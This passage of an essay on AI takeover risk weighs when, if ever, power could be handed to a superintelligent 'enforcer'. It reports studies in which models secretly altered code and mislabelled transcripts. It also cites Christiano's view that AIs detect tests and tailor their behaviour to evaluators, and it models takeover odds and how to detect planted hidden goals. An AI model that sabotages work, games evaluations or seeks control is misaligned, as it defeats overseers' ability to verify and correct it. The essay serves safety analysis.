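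Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found further failures in simulations of high-stakes work, including models that secretly changed code and others that mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These results show that bad behaviour is still possible after present training, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, because researchers set up the scenarios to find it.

Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", a conclusion he drew from the past year's progress. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by this Christiano meant that AIs pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that even a president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. An enforcer would have exactly this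 kind of power, except that people would have given it deliberately.

In an interview a few days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year at around 10%, and the chance of superintelligence in that time at about a third if nobody slows down. He did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better. If five approaches each had a 40% chance of working and failed independently, there would be a 92% chance that at least one worked. But they would probably fail for similar reasons, for instance because the AI was clever enough to see through all of them.

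He hopes AIs will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. This would be another case of weaker AIs helping to align stronger ones, but without a pause, and people would have only months to judge the answer.

### What would justify an irreversible handover

Nobody could take power back from the superintelligence, so the evidence that it is aligned would have to be good enough before it was given that power. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AIs might try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models better behaved or just better at the tests.

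More tests of the same sort would not necessarily help. Christiano told his audience in Toronto that AIs can notice when someone is testing them, and Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's view that AIs already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI has a serious flaw, and that a flawed AI passes every test it recognises and fails the rest. If a flawed AI would recognise 99% of tests, passing 100 tests lowers the chance of a flaw to about 4%, and passing 1,000 lowers it to about one in 200,000. If a flawed AI would recognise every test, the chance remains 10% however many tests the AI passes.

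The makers most need to know what the enforcer will do when nobody can stop it, but that situation would be the hardest to fake in a test. They would have to convince a superintelligence that it ruled the world when it didn't.

They would therefore need methods that can identify the AI's goals by examining how it works internally. Researchers can test such methods on planted flaws. One team trains some AIs to have hidden goals, and a second team tries to find those goals without being told which AIs have them. If the second team found 95% of the planted flaws and then found nothing wrong with the enforcer, an initial 10% chance that it had a flaw would fall to about 0.6%. This assumes that accidental flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which they might not be. The methods would also have to work on AIs that are cleverer than the people examining them and are trying to hide something.

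Knowing the enforcer's goals at one point in time would not be enough, because it would probably become far more capable after it took power. Researchers would need a theory of how an AI's goals change as its abilities grow, and they should have published predictions from that theory before each of several large jumps in ability and found them correct. Even Anthropic currently lists a sudden change with scale among the things its safety argument might have missed.

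People outside the company should be able to check all of this. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or remove any part of it, though it removed nothing. That arrangement may be tolerable for a product that its maker can withdraw, but a decision that binds everyone permanently should rest on public evidence, judged by people who have nothing to gain from a favourable answer.

How much remaining risk people should accept depends on what would happen if they waited. Suppose the best enforcer anyone could build today has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and another year's work would halve that. Handing over power now gives an 80% chance of a good outcome. If the year of waiting carries a 2% risk of some other disaster, waiting gives 88.2%. If it carries a 15% risk, waiting gives 76.5%, and people would do better to hand over power now.

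If the risk is 10%, Christiano's figure for a takeover in the coming year, waiting still comes out very slightly ahead, at 81%. A prohibition on building superintelligence would make waiting much safer if it held. The case for an early handover is therefore strongest where governments have failed to stop people from building one, which is also where the makers would have the least time to look for flaws.
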